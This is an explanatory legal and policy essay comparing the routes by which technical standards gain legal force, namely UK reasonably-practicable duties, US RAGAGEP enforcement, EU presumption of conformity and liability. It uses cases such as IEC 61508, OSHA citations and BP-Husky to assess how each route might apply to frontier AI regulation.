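# Legal routes for giving technical standards force, and which could transfer to frontier AI regulation

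## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document in which experts, usually working through a standards body, set out how to design, test or manage something. Standards cover cranes, chainsaws and the electronics that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Most are voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring one. But legislators, regulators and courts have found several ways to attach legal consequences to standards they did not write. Each of these ways is a legal route, meaning a legal rule that gives consequences to following or ignoring a standard.

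Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law defines them differently, often by the amount of computation used in training. The EU and some US states now require their developers to deal with serious risks, but the statutes give little technical detail on how. In older industries, standards have supplied much of this detail through at least five legal routes. It is not obvious which of these would suit a technology that changes within months and whose safety nobody can yet measure reliably.

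### Who writes standards

The main international bodies that write standards are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which covers electrical and electronic equipment. Europe has its own bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and each country has a national one. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes the European procedure. Technical experts from the national bodies draft the text in working groups, without pay from CEN or CENELEC, and must reach unanimity or at least consensus before a draft can move on. The national bodies then comment, the experts revise, and the national bodies vote. The European bodies try to reuse ISO and IEC texts where they exist, so one standard can carry an IEC number, an EN number and a BS EN number (the British edition) at once.

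A successful vote binds only other standards bodies. When CENELEC approved the machinery standard EN 62061 in December 2004, the national bodies had until November 2005 to publish or endorse the same text and until December 2007 to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The approval placed no duty on manufacturers. No parliament had voted on the text, and the committee had no power to inspect or fine anybody.

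### One standard in three legal systems

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A typical protective system has a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, a logic unit, and a valve that moves the plant to a safe state. The first edition appeared in 1998, and a second edition later replaced it (IEC, 2010). Sector standards based on it include IEC 61511 for chemical and other process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

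British employers must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The duty does not include a standard, but the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes BS EN 61508 in *Functional safety* as the "general benchmark of good practice". Lewis reported in the trade press that HSE would use IEC 61508 as its reference when deciding whether a company had reached a reasonably practicable level of safety.

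American law adopted much the same engineering by a different route. A federal rule on plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), but does not list those practices. In 1999 ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) whether ISA's 1996 standard for protective systems, S84.01, qualified. OSHA (2000) replied that S84.01 qualified because it was a national consensus standard, and that an employer who documented and met it, along with the rule's other requirements for such systems, would be compliant. OSHA declined to make S84.01 the only acceptable practice. According to the trade magazine Control Global, OSHA later gave the same recognition to the 2004 edition, which is IEC 61511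 with modifications. OSHA therefore recognized by name the process-industry offshoot of IEC 61508 rather than IEC 61508 itself.

OSHA also used the standard against Formosa Plastics after an April 2004 explosion at its plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. According to one item of the citation, quoted in Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*, the company had not documented that control systems installed before 1997 complied with good engineering practices such as S84.01.

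The relevant EU law is the Machinery Directive, which lists essential health and safety requirements. The European Commission can cite a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A manufacturer who follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the machine meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission (2022) named EN IEC 62061:2021 among the standards drafted for this purpose, so here too the legal reference is to an offshoot of IEC 61508. Using such standards remains voluntary, as the 61508 Association's *Linking a machine to a Process* (2023) points out, but following one can save designers much of the time they would spend assessing risks themselves.

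The three cases draw on the same family of engineering standards, but the legal value of following them differs considerably. A British plant operator that follows them has a strong argument that it has done enough. An American employer has used one of several acceptable ways to comply. A European machine-builder gets a formal presumption that it has complied, which an authority has to rebut.

### Five routes and how they differ

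Under a duty to do what is reasonably practicable, a firm weighs each further safety measure against the risk. The duty doesn't specify a standard, but a published one serves as evidence of what a competent firm would do. What is reasonably practicable can change as technology advances, so the 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2011) recommends periodic reviews for plants that predate IEC 61508.

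References to recognised good engineering practice, such as RAGAGEP in the United States, are a little stricter. The law requires the firm to follow published practice that its profession accepts. It does not specify a document, so the firm chooses one and records its choice.

A state-of-the-art clause requires a firm to match the best methods currently available. A standard may describe those methods well, but following it is not enough if it has fallen behind them.

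Presumption of conformity is the most formal route. A public authority asks for a standard, checks it and cites it, and the citation shifts the burden of proof.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. When an injured person sues for negligence, the court asks how much caution a reasonable firm would have shown (the standard of care), and either side can cite a technical standard as evidence. Ladkin (2019) discusses IEC 61508, which nominally expresses best practice, alongside the duty of care that English law and other common-law systems impose on those who design and operate dangerous equipment.

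The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Legal route | Who decides what good practice is | Who must prove compliance | What happens to a firm that departs from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably practicable duties | The firm first, then the regulator and, in a prosecution, the court | The firm must show that it could not reasonably have done more | It must show that its own measures control the risk as well |
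| Recognised good engineering practice | The profession, through published codes that the regulator accepts | The firm must document compliance; the regulator must prove a violation | It may rely on another recognised practice; without one it risks a penalty |
| State-of-the-art clause | Nobody in advance; the firm, and later an authority or court, compare methods | This depends on the statute, but often the firm must justify its choice | Nothing, if its own method is at least as good |
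| Presumption of conformity | A standards body drafts; the European Commission checks and cites | The firm shows that it followed the standard; an authority must then rebut the presumption | It loses the presumption and must argue from the text of the law |
| Liability for harm | A court, once someone has suffered harm | Usually the injured person | The departure can count as evidence of carelessness |

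None of the five makes departing from the standard an offence in itself. A firm that departs mostly has to explain more, which can be nearly as effective as a prohibition if the explaining is burdensome enough. OSHA's letter to ISA gives an example from outside the chemical rule, where employers have no duty to follow RAGAGEP but do have a general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. OSHA wrote that an employer whose protective systems depart from S84.01 may be in breach of that duty if hazards related to those systems could seriously harm employees.

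### Dated and undated references

A law can refer to one edition of a standard, which is called a dated reference, or to whichever edition is current. The EU's machinery citations are all dated. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) lists a start date for each edition and an end date for any edition the Commission has withdrawn. The dates of successive editions can overlap, which gives manufacturers time to switch. For EN 1127-1, on explosive atmospheres, the 2007 edition carried a presumption of conformity until July 2014, the 2011 edition from November 2011 to October 2021, and the 2019 edition from April 2020.

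Amendments to a standard take legal effect only after a delay. The Commission cited the IEC (2021) edition of 62061, which has since been amended in 2024 and 2026, but an amendment carries no presumption of conformity in the EU until the Commission cites it too.

An undated reference avoids that step, because a new edition applies as soon as the standards body publishes it. The RAGAGEP rule names no document at all, so OSHA could accept the 1996 standard and then its 2004 successor by writing two letters, without amending the rule. In its 2000 letter, OSHA said it had deliberately chosen not to write all the consensus codes into the rule.

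The drawback is that a private committee can then change what firms are legally expected to do before any public official has read the new text. Firms also lose some certainty about old equipment. The Formosa item concerned control systems from before 1997, and the company had to relate them to S84.01, which dates from 1996 and may well have been newer than all but the newest of them.

### Principles and rules

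Dating is one instance of a general trade-off in regulation between principles and rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, with rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by a specified protocol. Rules are more precise, give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce than principles, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know what behaviour would serve the goal. Requirements can also fall between the two, and the right balance can differ from one requirement to the next and change over time.

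A statute backed by a standard sits at two points on that spectrum, because the statute sets a broad principle and the standard sets detailed rules. Pouget and colleagues describe an EU system in which the legislator fixes the outcome and calls for state-of-the-art methods, while technical experts fill in the details and revise them as the state of the art changes. The legal route determines how tightly the detailed rules are tied to the principle. If following the standard creates a strong presumption of compliance, most firms will probably treat the standard as the law. If it is only evidence of compliance, firms have less to rely on because they can still be judged against the principle itself.

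For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulatory capacity. They think regulation should probably become more rule-based later. They assume that risks are poorly understood and change fast, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can live with the uncertainty. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

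The proposal assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, and that developers have reason to interpret broad principles in the least demanding way. This makes it hard for a regulator to judge whether a developer has interpreted a principle properly. The proposal therefore needs both oversight and capacity-building, because without them a principle-based regime would come close to self-regulation.

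### The instruments that now exist for frontier AI

The EU's AI Act takes the presumption of conformity from product law. CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited these standards, systems that meet them will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. The first standards concern high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses, and the Commission may later request standards for other parts of the Act. The drafters missed their April 2025 deadline. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

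For general-purpose AI models, the Act relies on a voluntary code of practice that providers may use to demonstrate compliance. The code's most demanding part applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations falls into this category. The code has less legal force than a cited harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity.

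California and New York instead require large developers to publish a frontier framework, which is the developer's own policy on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. The regulated company therefore writes the document that has legal consequences, and outside standards matter mainly through the parts that the company includes in its framework.

### Two tests for a legal route

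The first test is whether a route keeps up with technical change. A route passes to the extent that developers are soon legally expected to use a better safety method once they know of it, without new legislation. It is equally important that obsolete methods stop counting as sufficient, because otherwise the law will go on protecting firms that use them. Frontier AI developers release new models within months of one another, while twelve years passed between the first and second editions of IEC 61508.

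The second test is whether a route works while assurance methods are immature. This depends on what the route still requires of a firm, and whether anyone outside the firm can check that it has complied. An assurance method is a way to produce evidence that a system is safe enough, such as a test, an evaluation, an audit or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use). Mature fields often have numerical limits. Pouget and colleagues give the example of food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can check a sample against it. They think the experts drafting the AI Act's high-risk standards are unlikely to manage anything similar, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of product experience.

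Functional safety has had a small version of the same problem. It grades protective functions by safety integrity level, and a function that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less falls below the lowest grade. When nobody has yet determined a function's integrity, inspectors cannot establish whether BS EN 61511 applies, according to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*. HSE still expects competent staff, a clear specification of what the function must do, periodic testing and control over changes. It tells its inspectors to advise operators that these practices help to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A chemical plant operator can finish its risk assessment and then apply the standard, but a frontier AI developer does not yet have a scale comparable to safety integrity levels.

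## Duties to do what is reasonably practicable

Britain's general law on safety at work is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires every employer, again so far as is reasonably practicable, to run its business without exposing anyone else it may affect to health or safety risks.

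The same short provisions apply to a chemical works and a hairdresser. Breaching them is a criminal offence, and because section 3 concerns exposure to risk, a prosecutor can bring a case even if nobody has been hurt.

Elliott and Appleby, in *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, give the Act much of the credit for making British workplaces safer. More than 650 people a year died at work when it became law, and fewer than 200 a year when they wrote. They acknowledge that social and economic trends may have contributed. The decline of coal mining and heavy industry is an obvious candidate, so the figures are weak evidence for this wording of the duty.

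### Gross disproportion

The general duties do not define "reasonably practicable". The usual definition, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner's death. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as interchangeable with the statutory phrase except in formal legal documents.) The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk was insignificant in comparison.

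This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects any measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. Under *Edwards*, a measure that costs twice as much as the harm may still be compulsory. HSE calls the permitted ratio of cost to benefit the "disproportion factor" and quotes a judge's remark that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula of its own. Its inspectors do have rules of thumb for the factor. The nuclear safety division started from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a factor above 10 is unlikely even for an explosion that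 would kill 20 people.

HSE is more definite about what a firm may count as a cost. The firm can include installation, training, maintenance and the business it loses during a shutdown, but it must subtract any savings from the measure. If production is only deferred, the firm can count little more than the interest on the delayed income. It cannot count costs to other people. In litigation described below, the UK government said that British courts ignore the employer's financial position, so a struggling company cannot argue that it is unable to afford a measure.

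Under these rules, an AI developer that delayed a release for three months of extra safety testing could count permanently lost revenue as a cost, and this might be large if competitors overtook the model in the meantime. It could not count the harm to its customers, or to patients who might have benefited from research done with the model. Many arguments against slowing AI development rest on these wider benefits, so a regulator that borrowed the test would have to decide whether to keep excluding them.

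Section 40 of the 1974 Act reverses the usual burden of proof. In a prosecution for failing to do what was reasonably practicable, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A firm that never compared the available safeguards will find this hard to prove, even if it would have been right to reject them.

### How a standard becomes evidence

HSE inspectors normally start with established, relevant good practice rather than calculations, and HSE considers the decision straightforward where that practice fits the circumstances. A standard that describes good practice therefore has most of its effect before anyone estimates a probability. A firm can depart from good practice, but HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument for doing so unless the firm demonstrates "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective.

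Section 16 of the 1974 Act also lets HSE give a document more formal weight by approving it as a code of practice that offers practical guidance on the statutory duties. HSE can approve all or part of a document, whether it wrote the document itself or somebody else did. It must first consult other public bodies and get the Secretary of State's consent.

Under section 17, departing from an approved code does not in itself make anyone guilty of an offence or liable to a civil claim. But suppose the code tells operators to test a certain valve every six months, and a company tests it every two years. If the prosecution proves this departure, the court must treat the matter covered by that provision as proved against the company, unless the company satisfies the court that it met its legal duty in another way, perhaps through continuous electronic monitoring of the valve. Without section 17,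 the prosecution might have needed experts to establish that two years was too long.

Following an approved code presumably helps a defendant considerably, but neither section 17 nor section 40 provides that a firm which did so has complied. Under section 40, the issue is whether the firm could reasonably have done more. A standard may be out of date or written for a simpler plant. HSE gives the example of a combination of hazards that the good-practice documents do not cover. In such cases the firm has to consider measures beyond the standard, and cost-benefit analysis becomes useful.

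The duty can therefore keep up with technical change without an amendment to the Act. Once a better safeguard is available at a tolerable price, a firm that ignores it will struggle to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Approved codes adapt more slowly. If an outside body revises a code, the new text has no effect under section 17 until HSE approves it, with the same consultation and ministerial consent as before. Section 15 offers a faster route because it lets health and safety regulations refer to a document as revised from time to time. This is an undated reference and has the drawback already described.

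### The challenge in the EU Court

In 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to court over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, and let member states make exceptions only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission objected that British employers could escape responsibility by showing that a safety measure would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble. The directive's preamble states that safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The Commission also pointed out that the British and Irish delegations had asked for a similar qualifier in the directive, without success.

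The UK government replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one, and that it left member states to choose the form of liability. The UK had chosen automatic criminal liability with one narrow defence.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action. The Court held that the directive did not require member states to make employers liable regardless of fault. The Commission had also argued that the British wording narrowed the duty itself. But the Commission had conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, and the Court found that it had not made clear enough what the duty did require. The Commission had therefore not met its burden of proving an infringement.

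The British wording survived mainly because the case against it was incomplete. The judges recorded the argument about economic considerations but did not rule on it. In *Being reasonable*, McDonald thought the matter might not end there because of the opinion of Advocate General Mengozzi, the Court's adviser in the case. Mengozzi, however, had also favoured dismissal. Now that Britain has left the EU, the question matters mostly to those who want to read the British test into EU law, as one account of the AI Act does.

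### What the test requires when nobody knows the probability

HSE illustrates the calculation with a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340, and the chance of one is about 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE multiplies the casualties by their monetary values, the annual probability and the number of years, which makes eliminating the risk worth £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate it.

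The next example is invented, and transfers the same method to an AI developer. A safeguard costs £20 million and would entirely prevent an accident that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. A prevented death is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10. The probability covers the whole period for which the safeguard would operate, and the calculation leaves out injuries and discounting. The most that the developer must spend is then

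disproportion factor × probability × deaths × value of a prevented death.

| Probability of the accident | Value of preventing it | Most the developer must spend | Must it adopt the £20 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £20,000 | £200,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | £200,000 | £2 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2 million | £20 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | £200 million | Yes |

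Uncertainty about the probability can easily matter more here than the value of a prevented death or the disproportion factor. The checklist values a prevented death at £1,336,800, a figure from 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a more recent estimate of what a fatal accident at work costs individuals, which is £2,012,000 in 2025 prices (£1,694,000 in human costs and £317,900 in financial costs). The cost to society as a whole would be higher. But doubling the value would only move the borderline from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and lowering the disproportion factor from 10 to 2 would move it to 1 in 2,000.

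In its checklist for these calculations, HSE notes that inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and asks firms either to use cautious figures or to show that the likely error would not change the answer. At a probability of one in a million, the hypothetical safeguard costs 1,000 times its benefit, which is a hundred times the permitted ratio. A developer would have an excellent defence for omitting the safeguard if its estimate were reliable to within a factor of three, but no defence if the true probability could be a thousand times higher.

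Chemical engineers can estimate the probability of an accident from the failure records of pumps, valves and vessels. Frontier AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and the tests they run on their models have measurement problems. Two competent experts could therefore honestly disagree, with one giving the first probability in the table and the other giving the last.

On paper, this uncertainty counts against the developer, which has to prove gross disproportion and cannot do so if nobody can rule out a probability above 1 in 10,000. In practice, an inspector deciding whether to prosecute would know that the developer's experts would defend the low estimate and that no established standard contradicted them. If a court preferred the high estimate, the same reasoning could justify demands for almost any safeguard. The duty would then be either very weak or nearly unlimited,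 depending on an estimate that nobody could check.

HSE's preference for good practice avoids some of this difficulty, because an inspector who can point to a published practice that competent firms follow does not need to settle the probability first. But HSE turns to cost-benefit analysis where good practice is missing or out of date. Frontier AI has the worst inputs for that analysis, yet regulators would need it more there than in other fields, because good practice would be missing or out of date much of the time.

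### Acceptable residual risk in the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and no method for weighing the cost of a further safeguard.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes to fill the gap with the British idea of risk that is as low as reasonably practicable. British safety practice treats some risks as intolerable, some as broadly acceptable, and those in between as tolerable only if firms reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Teichmann matches these zones to the AI Act's categories. Prohibited uses such as social scoring are intolerable, spam filters and video games are broadly acceptable, and high-risk systems fall in between. A provider of a high-risk system would have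 to keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the best available measures still left an unacceptable risk, the provider should not deploy the system.

This reading is attractive in practice because the British test requires a provider to list further safeguards and justify rejecting each one. If the law said only "acceptable", a provider could just announce that it accepts the risk.

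The wording of Article 9 is less favourable, though. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". That is closer to "physically possible", which the Court of Appeal distinguished from "reasonably practicable" in 1949. An authority could argue that a provider must make any technically feasible design change, whatever it costs. Teichmann also gives little support for the gross-disproportion reading. The footnote to that passage cites an article on acceptable investment risk, and the 2007 judgment helps little because the Court never approved weighing cost against safety.

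A further difficulty is that the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Teichmann acknowledges that harms such as discrimination and lost privacy are hard to quantify, and suggests judging the remaining risk against legal standards such as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That is sensible, but it leaves little room for a test of gross disproportion, because unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if removing it would be expensive.

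Even if courts accepted the whole argument, it would apply to frontier AI only indirectly, because Article 9 governs high-risk systems and separate provisions govern general-purpose models. A frontier developer would have to meet Article 9 if it supplied a high-risk system itself, such as one that sorts job applications. Having a model capable enough to pose a systemic risk would not by itself trigger that duty.

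### Whether the 1974 Act already covers AI developers

Section 3 of the 1974 Act, read literally, could already apply to an AI company in Britain, because such a company employs people and conducts an undertaking, and its models may affect members of the public. HSE describes the section's scope as very broad. If a company released a model that made it much easier to produce a dangerous pathogen, a prosecutor could argue that the company had exposed the public to a health risk. The company could then have to prove that further safeguards were not reasonably practicable.

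The argument has several weak points. Section 3 concerns health and safety, so it would not cover fraud, election interference or most economic harm. A company would also argue that the criminal who misused the model had created the risk. Geography is a larger problem, because the Act applies to work outside Great Britain only where the government has extended it by a special order, and many leading developers train their models in the United States. It is unclear how far an American company's British office would be responsible for a model the company built in California.

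HSE would also have to choose to bring the case. Because section 3 is so broad, HSE has a policy to guide enforcing authorities in using their discretion, and it takes its general health and safety priorities into account. There appears to be no reported prosecution of an AI developer under the section, and HSE would have to take inspectors' time away from hazards such as falls from scaffolding to pursue an untested theory about model misuse.

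The same Act gives ministers stronger powers. Section 15 allows them to make detailed health and safety regulations. Section 3 itself allows regulations requiring employers to give the public information about how they run their business, where this might affect people's health or safety. In principle, a government could use these powers to make AI developers disclose some of their safety practices, much as US state laws do, without passing a new statute. But Parliament wrote the Act with factories in mind, so this would stretch it, and developers would probably challenge the regulations in court.

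### The objection that the duty is too vague

A firm that faces criminal punishment can fairly expect to know in advance what the law requires. Neither the general duties nor the courts specify how far the burden of a precaution must outweigh the risk before it counts as grossly disproportionate. Decades of standards, inspections and prosecutions have made the duty more predictable for chemical companies, but frontier AI developers would start with almost none of these. A cautious developer might therefore withhold a useful model even as a competitor releases a similar one and relies on its lawyers. Duties of reasonable care, which some US state bills have proposed for AI developers, are open to the same objection.

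Defenders of the British approach can reply that it puts the burden of proof on whoever knows the system. The government took roughly this view in 1975, when an MP asked it to place the burden under section 40 on the prosecution. Harold Walker refused in a written answer (HC Deb 18 February 1975), saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty. The argument applies fairly well to AI developers, who know which safeguards their engineers proposed, which ones their managers rejected and how much each would have cost. An outside regulator might need months to find this out, and might never learn of a safeguard that existed only as a proposal.

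Defenders can also argue that the qualifier "reasonably practicable" makes the duty less strict. The European Court of Justice noted that supporters of the qualifier had proposed it for the 1989 directive because an absolute duty of safety would cause problems in common-law countries, where judges must apply the written law literally. A literal duty to ensure that an AI model never harms anyone would be impossible to meet.

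The reply is convincing about safeguards but much less so about probabilities. A developer knows better than anyone what another month of testing would cost, but it may not know the chance of a catastrophe. The burden of proof only determines who loses the case when evidence is missing, so the developer still cannot tell in advance how much safety work would be enough.

### What a regulator would need

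A regulator applying this duty to frontier AI would need to see a developer's reasoning before release, because a prosecution after an accident that killed 10,000 people would be of little use. British law already requires offshore oil operators to submit a safety case to the regulator before they start work. The law could likewise require AI developers to report the safeguards they considered, their reasons for rejecting some of them, and the estimates they relied on. The regulator would need staff who could challenge those estimates, the kind of capacity that Schuett and colleagues want governments to build.

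It would also need a rule for cases where experts disagree widely. One option, in keeping with HSE's demand for cautious inputs, is to make the developer use the highest credible probability unless it has evidence that the probability is lower. In the invented example, this would raise the spending limit from £200,000 to £200 million. Such a rule is a political choice about who should bear the consequences of not knowing the risk, and it would be better for a legislature or a minister to make that choice openly than for a judge to make it in the first prosecution.

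Most of all, the regulator would need some published good practice, so that developers and inspectors did not have to begin every case by disputing a probability. A code like those in section 16 could serve even while the science is immature, because the regulator would only have to identify things that a competent developer does, without claiming that they make a model safe. Examples include restricting access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), investigating incidents and testing safeguards before release. A developer could use a better method if it could satisfy a court that the method met the duty. Since every revision would need consultation and ministerial consent, the code should keep to practices that are likely to last. Particular test methods change too quickly for that process, so a regulator could instead treat them as ordinary evidence of good practice.

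## Legal references to recognised good engineering practice

American law on hazardous chemical plants starts from published practice and does not require employers to weigh cost against risk. The federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, took effect in 1992 and refers to recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices. It covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals above listed quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids in one place, with exceptions such as retail facilities.

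eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition of the rule, requires employers to follow recognised good engineering practice in both their equipment and their inspection and testing procedures. If equipment follows a practice that has fallen out of general use, the employer must instead determine and document that the equipment is safe. Employers must also correct any equipment outside acceptable limits before using it again, unless they take measures to keep the plant safe until the repair.

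### From choosing a practice to receiving a citation

The employer first chooses which practice to follow. *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), a memorandum that still guides OSHA's inspectors, gives the example of relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and ISO publish slightly different documents on installing them, and OSHA accepts either.

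The document an employer chooses to follow has to suit the plant. OSHA can cite a refinery solely for inspecting its vessels under a document written for ammonia refrigeration. It is also wary of employers who pick single provisions from several documents, because committees write each document's requirements to be applied together.

Next, the employer documents that its equipment complies. Inspectors record the age of the equipment and which edition of the document the employer selected. If they find that the equipment departs from that document, they cite the employer for failing to document compliance, describe the hazard and refer to the document. OSHA reasons that an employer cannot document that equipment complies when it does not, so it treats the duty to keep records as a duty to comply.

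If the employer has not chosen a document, the inspector refers to a suitable one with the words "such as", the wording used in the Formosa citation. Galassi warned that inspectors had sometimes chosen wrongly, citing API's relief-valve documents against ammonia refrigeration plants, to which those documents did not apply.

### What counts as recognised

OSHA accepts several kinds of document as recognised good engineering practice. Some are codes that governments have widely adopted, such as the national electrical code. Others come from bodies like the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which must show that their committees are diverse and broadly representative. OSHA also accepts widely adopted documents produced without such committees, such as the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets on chlorine and bleach safety. A company's internal standard can also qualify, for instance where it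 covers unusual equipment that no published document addresses, but it must still represent recognised and generally accepted practice.

The 2016 memorandum replaced Galassi (2015), *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, which was stricter. The two differ mainly on internal standards and the force of "shall" and "should".

| Situation | 2015 memorandum | 2016 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
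| The employer uses an internal standard where a published one exists | The internal standard must be at least as protective | Inspectors assess whether it represents recognised practice |
| The employer departs from a "shall" provision | OSHA presumes a violation | OSHA presumes a violation, but the employer may explain its reasons |
| The employer departs from a "should" provision | Inspectors look for evidence that the alternative is at least as protective | OSHA presumes no violation, and the employer need not document the departure if it documents overall compliance |
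| The employer does what the document says it "should not" do | OSHA presumes a violation | OSHA presumes no violation |

Galassi described the new text as a clarification that did not substantively change OSHA's enforcement policy. AFPM (2016), the refiners' trade association, said instead that OSHA had agreed to the revision to settle a lawsuit by AFPM, API and the American Chemistry Council, and that the new text addressed all of AFPM's primary concerns. AFPM had an obvious interest in claiming a victory, but the change in the last row of the table seems to be more than a clarification.

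### The BP-Husky case

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears challenges to OSHA's citations, first interpreted the phrase in *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc.* (2018). The case arose from a 2009 inspection of an Ohio refinery that BP operated for BP-Husky.

The central dispute was about relief valves. A pipe connects each valve to the vessel it protects, and friction in the pipe reduces the pressure that reaches the valve. If the loss is too large, the valve can open and shut rapidly and may fail. API's document states that the loss "should not exceed 3 percent" of the pressure at which the valve opens, but allows more if an engineering analysis supports it. BP's policy allowed up to 7% on existing valves. OSHA cited BP over eleven valves, arguing that 3% was the only recognised practice.

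The Labor Department, which argued OSHA's case, said that no refinery could use the exception because API had never explained how to do the analysis. The Commission disagreed, because API's text required an analysis but no particular method, and API had adopted the exception in 1994 and reaffirmed it twice. The majority also held that the most relevant source was the one the employer had relied on. It dismissed the citations for all eleven valves without deciding whether BP's 7% limit was good practice, because in its view the Department had based its whole case on 3%.

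Commissioner Attwood agreed that 3% was not the only acceptable limit, but thought the Commission should have examined BP's own limit of 7%. Manufacturers supplied these valves set to close again once the pressure had fallen by 7%, so BP's limit left no safety margin. BP's outside consultant had recommended 5% nine months before the inspection. Attwood would have upheld the citations for five valves with losses between 6.3% and 8.8%.

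OSHA had proposed $2.87 million in penalties for 65 alleged violations at the refinery. More than eight years after it issued the citations, two violations and a $7,000 penalty remained.

Both violations concerned old equipment. The refinery dated from 1919, and parts of its fire-fighting water system still connected to pipes that served other purposes. BP's own expert testified that nobody would design a new refinery that way, and BP produced no document showing that the connections were safe. The Commission held that OSHA did not have to prove an actual hazard, because the rule presumes one where equipment follows an outdated practice. At least in this case, OSHA found it easier to show that a practice was outdated than to prove what current practice required. A similar clause could require an AI developer to justify continuing to use a test that the field had abandoned.

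The rule's timing would transfer less well. The Commission held that the duty to document compliance is tied to the hazard analysis, which employers must update every five years, and does not apply continuously between updates. A frontier developer releases several generations of models in that time.

### Why American law avoids binding firms to future editions

When a federal regulation makes a particular private document binding, it normally fixes the edition. Office of the Federal Register regulations limit such a reference to the approved edition and exclude later revisions. As of August 2026, for example, a definition in the process-safety rule still relied on ASTM D-86-62, a 1962 method for testing petroleum products.

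The restriction exists because a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it imposes new duties, and an undated reference would bypass that process. OSHA cannot avoid the process by issuing a memorandum. After a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, it tried to use one to narrow the exemption for retail facilities by adopting a definition from a Department of Commerce manual. The change would have brought bulk suppliers to farmers under the rule and affected up to 4,800 facilities. Two trade associations and several businesses challenged it before the D.C. Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the court held that OSHA had in effect issued a new standard, which required formal rulemaking.

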